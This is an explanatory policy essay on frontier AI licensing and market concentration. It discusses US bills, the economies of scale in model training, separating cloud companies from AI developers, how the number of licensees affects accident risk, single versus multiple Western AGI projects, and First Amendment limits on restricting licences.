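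Other bills use size or computing power similarly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a safety bill that some people in Washington considered the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest but thinks divided government makes the content and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For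 AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Two proposals come closer to licensing the models themselves. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would make Department of Energy testing mandatory for developers above a computing threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was operating (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, so the pause would apply to more developers. A computing threshold treats a start-up and the largest developer alike if their models are the same size. To give the start-up an advantage, Congress would have to add a separate test of what each applicant already holds.

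## Should a frontier AI licence exclude or restrict firms that already hold AI assets?

The effect of a limit on holdings depends on why so few firms build frontier models. Keeping out the leading firms will raise costs if they lead because models are cheaper to provide at large scale, but it could let in better developers if they lead because they control chips and data centres that rivals need. Economists who studied the industry in 2023 and 2024 found that both explanations were partly true.

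### High training costs and cheap copies

A developer pays much of the cost of a model before anyone uses it. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question costs very little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that this cost structure pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve customers more cheaply than several.

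Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per unit of use to run, and customers want a billion units a year. If one developer serves them all for a year, the average cost is $2 per unit. If five developers each train their own model and split the customers equally, the average cost is $6 per unit, because customers are paying for five models that do the same work.

Other features of the industry add to this advantage. The same model can plan holidays and check computer code, so a developer can spread its training costs over many industries. Late entrants must also compete for scarce data, chips and engineers. Vipra and Korinek thought a single producer would be the most efficient in theory, but would also have a lot of market power.

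They wanted the market to stay open to a better developer and the leading developers to meet standards like those for public utilities, but they did not want regulators to choose the number of firms. One option was a licence conditional on rules for safety, prices and quality of service. These are conduct conditions, so they would not limit the size of a developer that met them.

A market with economies of scale can support more than one firm. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if total revenue is more than double the cost of training, two developers can split it and both cover their costs. With $10 billion of revenue and a training cost of $3 billion each, three developers could do so. But this assumes that total revenue stays the same as developers enter. If a price war cut it to $5 billion, only one could recover its costs.

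### Competition among models, concentration in compute

Vipra and Korinek's first paper, in September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 had a significant technological lead. By November 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 developers whose models had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare the answers of two models. The top two models, from OpenAI and Google, were so close that users could be expected to prefer the leader's answer over the other's only 55 per cent of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

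OpenAI also cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to favour concentration, so they had revised their description of the market more than their theory. The 2024 evidence doesn't show how many leading developers there were in 2026, when one White House official counted at least five and David Sacks counted two.

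Market shares were also less even than capabilities. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30 per cent. Together they contribute 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index if a regulator treats them as separate firms, and 4,761 if it treats them as one. The choice of attribution rule therefore changes the index by 2,340 points, far more than most mergers do.

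The industries that supply developers are more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes a cloud market dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and Samsung is the only other company that can make chips as small and powerful. Both companies need machines that only ASML makes.

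New developers therefore entered the model market as customers of a few suppliers, and they may come to depend on those suppliers even more. Belfield (2024) projected in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the cost of a frontier training run would rise from $10–100 million to $10–100 billion within a decade if past trends continued. He thought this would rule out almost every company except the largest technology firms and developers partnered with them.

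A cap on the number of frontier models a firm may hold would restrict the part of the industry where entry has been easiest. A cross-ownership rule between data centres and developers has a better economic case, because it addresses a bottleneck that new developers have not been able to avoid.

### Separating cloud companies from developers

Narechania and Sitaraman propose such a rule. They divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and suggest structural separation between the cloud and the layers above it. A cloud company would sell computing power to every developer and would have no models or applications of its own to favour.

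A milder rule would let the cloud company keep its lab but make it charge every developer the same price. The company would still have an advantage. Suppose an hour on one chip costs it $2 to provide and it charges everyone $3. If its lab and a rival each use 100 million hours, each pays $300 million. But $100 million of the lab's payment is profit for its parent, so the group as a whole spends only $200 million on computing that costs the rival $300 million.

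It could also give its own lab the newest chips first, which would be even harder to prove. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation mainly because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can see whether a company owns a forbidden business without investigating how it treats each customer. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake.

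They doubt that antitrust lawsuits would be enough. In a 2009 case, rival internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled against them because AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale. A developer with the same complaint about a cloud company could lose for the same reason.

Vipra and Korinek go further in one respect, suggesting that regulators could bar cloud companies from investing in developers at all. Such a ban would prevent a cloud company from owning, for example, 30 per cent of a developer, which a rule against running both businesses might allow. They treat breaking up AI companies as a last resort if other measures fail to keep the market open.

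One of two good arguments against separation is that cloud companies have funded much of the competition among developers. By late 2024 Microsoft had provided OpenAI with close to $14 billion, and both Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic. If a ban had applied from the start, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed similar sums from other investors. Some developers might have found the money, but there could also have been fewer leading developers.

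Integration can also save money. Google trains its models on chips it designed itself. Separating chips from models would lose a real saving if the chips suit the models better because one company planned both, but not if the lab's computing is cheaper only because its parent doesn't charge it the usual profit margin. A regulator would find it hard to tell these two cases apart from the outside. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that chips and cloud services may work better together, and in that case they would keep the two together but separate them from models and applications.

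Proponents of separation argue that it encourages innovation, as similar rules for internet providers encouraged innovation in websites and other online services. The comparison fits AI applications better than frontier models, because thousands of people could afford to start a website once they had equal access to the network, while a start-up with equal access to chips would still need billions to train a frontier model.

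### From the 2023 draft to the published article

Narechania and Sitaraman originally gave licensing a larger place in their argument, and an October 2023 draft of their article included a subsection on licences and other restrictions on entry. They gave three reasons why governments use them. The first is safety, as with airlines and nuclear power stations. The second is preventing wasteful competition, as when American railway companies built duplicate lines and then drove one another into bankruptcy or merger. The third is universal service, because rivals may compete for urban customers, who are cheap to serve, and leave rural ones without electricity.

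They thought that licences could ensure that models were safe and effective, and could require cloud companies to check who their customers were. They also thought that restricting entry might prevent wasteful investment in models. The article published in 2024 has no subsection on licensing. It keeps separation, equal access and other tools, but mentions licensing only in passing, with a warning in a footnote that compliance could make entry harder.

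The argument about waste supports issuing fewer licences, so it is hard to reconcile with an attack on monopoly. A government that accepted it would protect the first railway from a second one and then control its fares. A diversification preference does the opposite, accepting some duplication in order to have more owners. A licensing authority would have to choose between these aims before deciding how to weigh an applicant's holdings.

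### Whether licensing itself protects incumbents

Critics of AI licensing object more fundamentally that the licence itself creates concentration. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that if only licensed companies may build the most advanced models, a handful will control them. Thousands of products would then share the same weaknesses. For example, a job applicant could be rejected by every employer that used the same model to screen candidates. These companies would also decide what their models may discuss, influence their users' opinions, and gain more power over policy by dismissing critics as uninformed outsiders.

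Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that licensing would bring much safety, since malicious developers could ignore it. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres ever more closely as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. They think licensing could delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few years at most.

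Belfield is more optimistic about enforcement because he focuses on the frontier, where training requires a huge and visible concentration of chips. A government could require a company to accept oversight before accumulating that many chips. His view is compatible with falling costs, since reaching a given capability gets cheaper while training the newest models gets more expensive. But if the regulator raises the licensing threshold as the frontier advances, it will license only a few firms and leave older dangerous capabilities unregulated. If it keeps the threshold fixed, it will have to license more and smaller developers every year.

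A concentration limit would only partly address the criticism that licensing entrenches incumbents. Reserving one of five licences for a newcomer would help only those that could afford to meet the safety standards, so a university group without the money for audits and security would gain nothing. Having five separate owners might also do little to reduce shared weaknesses if most products still relied on the same model. If compliance costs keep rivals out, reducing those costs or requiring licences for fewer kinds of model would help more than favouring small applicants.

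Avoiding licences would not prevent capture either. Vipra and Korinek expect a concentrated AI industry to lobby heavily because it has so much at stake, and unlicensed companies would do so too. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger against a broad licence covering many ordinary models than against a narrow one covering a few very expensive training runs, which most developers could not afford anyway.

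### How the number of licensees affects the risk of an accident

Spreading licences among more firms could also make a serious accident more likely. Suppose each licensee has a 2 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that *n* licensees all avoid an accident that year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is about 4 per cent with two licensees and about 11 per cent with six.

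Independence is a strong assumption because developers use similar training methods and the same kinds of chips, and may rely on the same safety tests. The table shows what happens if some of the risk comes from a flaw they all share.

| Licensees | All risk independent | About half the risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 6.9% | 2% |

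An accident is least likely in the last column, but if one developer has an accident there, all six do. The expected number of accidents is the same in every column, so whether shared flaws are better or worse depends on the kind of accident. If a fault forces a developer to withdraw its model for a month, customers are much better off when the other five models still work. Shared flaws are better when the danger is that a model helps someone start a pandemic, because one failure is enough to cause that harm and five working models would do little to limit it.

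Competition may also change each developer's 2 per cent risk of an accident. Vipra and Korinek warn that rivals may neglect safety research to release models sooner. If that raised each developer's risk to 3 per cent, the chance of an accident among six independent developers would be almost 17 per cent. Forethought points out that rivals may also examine one another's systems and compete for customers who want safe models. If this lowered each developer's risk to 1 per cent, the chance of an accident among the six would be just under 6 per cent. Each of the six would have to reduce its risk to about a third of 1 per cent for them to be as safe together as one developer with a 2 per cent risk.

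A single licensee might also take more risks. Vipra and Korinek think monopoly profits could pay for faster progress towards more powerful and dangerous models. If one developer trained six frontier models in a year, and each had an independent 2 per cent risk, the combined risk would again be 11 per cent. The number of models may therefore matter more than the number of companies, and a regulator worried about accidents could limit training runs directly.

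This arithmetic is an argument against issuing more licences, but it has little bearing on who should get a fixed number of them. If five developers each have a 2 per cent risk, the total risk is 9.6 per cent. Replacing one of them with a newcomer that has equally good safety measures leaves the total unchanged. If inexperience doubles the newcomer's risk to 4 per cent, the total rises to 11.5 per cent. A regulator could avoid most of that increase by applying the preference only to applicants that have passed the same safety test, although a newcomer's record would give the regulator less evidence.

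### One Western project or several

If more developers mean more accidents, it might be safest to have only one. Forethought compared a single Western project to build AGI with several competing projects. The table summarises its main arguments.

| Issue | In favour of one project | Against one project |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | It would have no Western rival to beat | Regulation could slow several projects, and rivals may also compete on safety |
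| Racing with China | Combined computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause | Bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might combine its own projects |
| Theft of models | It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them | It would attract more serious attacks, and the government could help to protect several projects |
| Concentration of power | Officials could design checks and balances | The project might ignore them once it was powerful, and no rival could expose it |

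Forethought's best guess is that a single AI project would probably be worse than several, because it would concentrate power. At the extreme, a small group could use its sole access to the best AI to seize permanent control of the country. Forethought stresses how uncertain this is, and says no one should be very confident that centralisation would be good. It also thinks that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

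The argument about power matters most to a licensing authority. A rule that a single project must sell access to everyone is a conduct condition, which officials can later waive. With several projects, competition forces each to sell its best models, whether or not officials require it. A regulator can also reduce racing among them. Forethought suggests that projects could need a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model, which would be a development licence.

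Belfield prefers a single project with more than one government in charge. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would train frontier models at shared sites and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties and ranks it first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks the national project first on security and the private one first on feasibility.

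Belfield's rankings are judgments rather than measurements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle. They also omit the alternative that matters most here, several private developers under one licensing system. His practical argument is stronger. Allies are part of the chip supply chain and could share costs that may reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies grouped in tiers by contribution. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

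Dividing control among allies would limit what one government could do with the project, as Intelsat's voting rules did for satellites. But it would not give customers another supplier, and a concentration limit would serve no purpose in a market with only one licensee.

Forethought describes a design between one project and several. A central project would train the underlying models and test their safety, but could do nothing else with them. Private companies would get access to models close to the frontier, adapt them and sell products. This is also structural separation, but it separates training from selling instead of cloud from models.

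If six companies sold products based on the project's model, they could compete on price and service, and a licensing authority could cap each company's market share. The West would have only one frontier developer, so its companies would not race to train larger models. But all six products could share a hidden flaw. The project's staff would also have the most capable model first, and the public would depend on the government to stop them from using it for other purposes. The design deals well with high prices but less well with the abuse of power that worries Forethought most.

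### Three applicants for two licences

Where several developers remain, the choice of instrument matters less than it may seem, because much depends on which assets the regulator attributes to each applicant. Suppose a government offers two licences to train models above a computing threshold, and three applicants pass its safety test. The government then scores each applicant on safety and competence.

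| Applicant | AI assets | Score out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | A leading model, and 30 per cent of the country's AI data-centre capacity | 76 |
| Birch | A leading model but no data centres; the cloud company Meridian owns 30 per cent of its shares and supplies all its computing power under an exclusive ten-year contract | 72 |
| Cedar | No model on sale and no data centres; it rents computing power from several suppliers, one year at a time | 62 |

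Meridian has 25 per cent of the country's data-centre capacity. Under a narrow attribution rule, Birch counts as holding Meridian's data centres only if Meridian has most of the votes in Birch, which it doesn't. Under a broad rule, any stake of 5 per cent or more is enough.

The government considers three options. A bar would exclude anyone with more than 10 per cent of data-centre capacity. A diversification preference would give 20 extra points to an applicant with neither a leading model nor data centres, 10 to one with only one of these, and none to one with both. Under a conditional licence, holdings would not affect who wins, but any winner with data centres would have to serve rival developers on equal terms.

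| Instrument | Narrow attribution | Broad attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | Birch and Cedar win | Cedar wins, and nobody can take the other licence |
| Preference | Birch (82) and Cedar (82) beat Alder (76) | Cedar (82) and Alder (76) beat Birch (72) |
| Conditional licence | Alder and Birch win, and only Alder must open its data centres | Alder and Birch win, and the condition also covers Meridian's data centres |

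Cedar wins under both the bar and the preference, whichever attribution rule applies. Alder never passes the bar. Birch's result depends on the attribution rule, although its business is the same in both columns.

Here the broad rule works against its aim of limiting concentration. Combined with the bar, it leaves a single licensee with a monopoly. Combined with the preference, it gives a licence to Alder, which owns more data centres than anyone else, instead of Birch, which owns none. Alder wins because the rule treats a 30 per cent stake as full ownership, so both firms score zero for diversification and Alder has the better record. The FCC's 1965 criteria gave partial stakes less weight. If Birch got 5 points for being only partly owned, it would beat Alder by 77 to 76.

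The conditional licence avoids these results but does nothing for Cedar, which has the lowest score. It is also hard to apply to Birch, because the broad rule requires Birch to open data centres that it doesn't own or control. Meridian controls them but has no licence that the authority could revoke. The authority could instead make Birch end the exclusive contract and keep Meridian's representatives off its board. If data centres needed their own licence, as Smith proposed in 2024, the authority could impose the condition on Meridian directly.

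Birch resembles several real developers. Korinek and Vipra listed the large technology companies that had invested in AI firms by late 2024. Microsoft had stakes in OpenAI, Inflection and the French developer Mistral. Nvidia had invested in all three and in at least three other AI firms. A rule that counted stakes of any size would put OpenAI and Mistral in one group because Nvidia had invested in both, though they compete for customers. Anthropic's investors included Alphabet, which also owned a leading lab outright, and Amazon, Alphabet's rival in the cloud market, so it isn't obvious whose asset a rule should treat Anthropic as.

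Shareholdings may also be the wrong measure, because a developer can depend on a supplier through a contract alone. If Meridian sold its whole stake in Birch but kept the ten-year contract, Birch would pass the broad test but be just as dependent as before. Vipra and Korinek found in 2023 that exclusive and preferential contracts between cloud companies and developers were common. A better test might attribute a supplier's data centres to a developer that gets more than half of its computing power from that supplier and can't leave within a year. Birch would fail this test because of its contract, and Cedar would pass even though it owns no chips.

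Companies can also avoid both kinds of test. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. A rule that covered only share purchases and supply contracts would have missed all three deals, although each left a possible competitor much weaker. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund its rivals. If investors complied, a regulator would have fewer shared investors to trace, but new firms like Cedar would find it harder to raise money.

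### Constitutional limits in the United States

In the United States, an applicant in Alder's position would probably go to court. It could argue that a model produces text and images, that publishing the model is a form of speech, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from refusing a licence because the applicant already has too large a voice. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from newspaper owners, largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce.

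The scarcity argument applies poorly to frontier AI. Two developers can train models in the same city without interfering with each other, so the government would create a shortage by fixing the number of licences. The argument would be stronger if the government were allocating something physically limited, such as federal land or electricity for data centres. A rule about who may own data centres also has less to do with speech than a rule about who may release a model.

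The government's stated reason could matter as much as the rule itself. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably worry that a few developers will set the limits of acceptable speech, a concern that resembles the FCC's old argument for spreading media ownership. But if officials refused Alder a licence to widen the range of opinions models express, a court might suspect them of favouring some opinions over others. They could defend the refusal more easily with evidence that Alder had overcharged rival developers for computing power.
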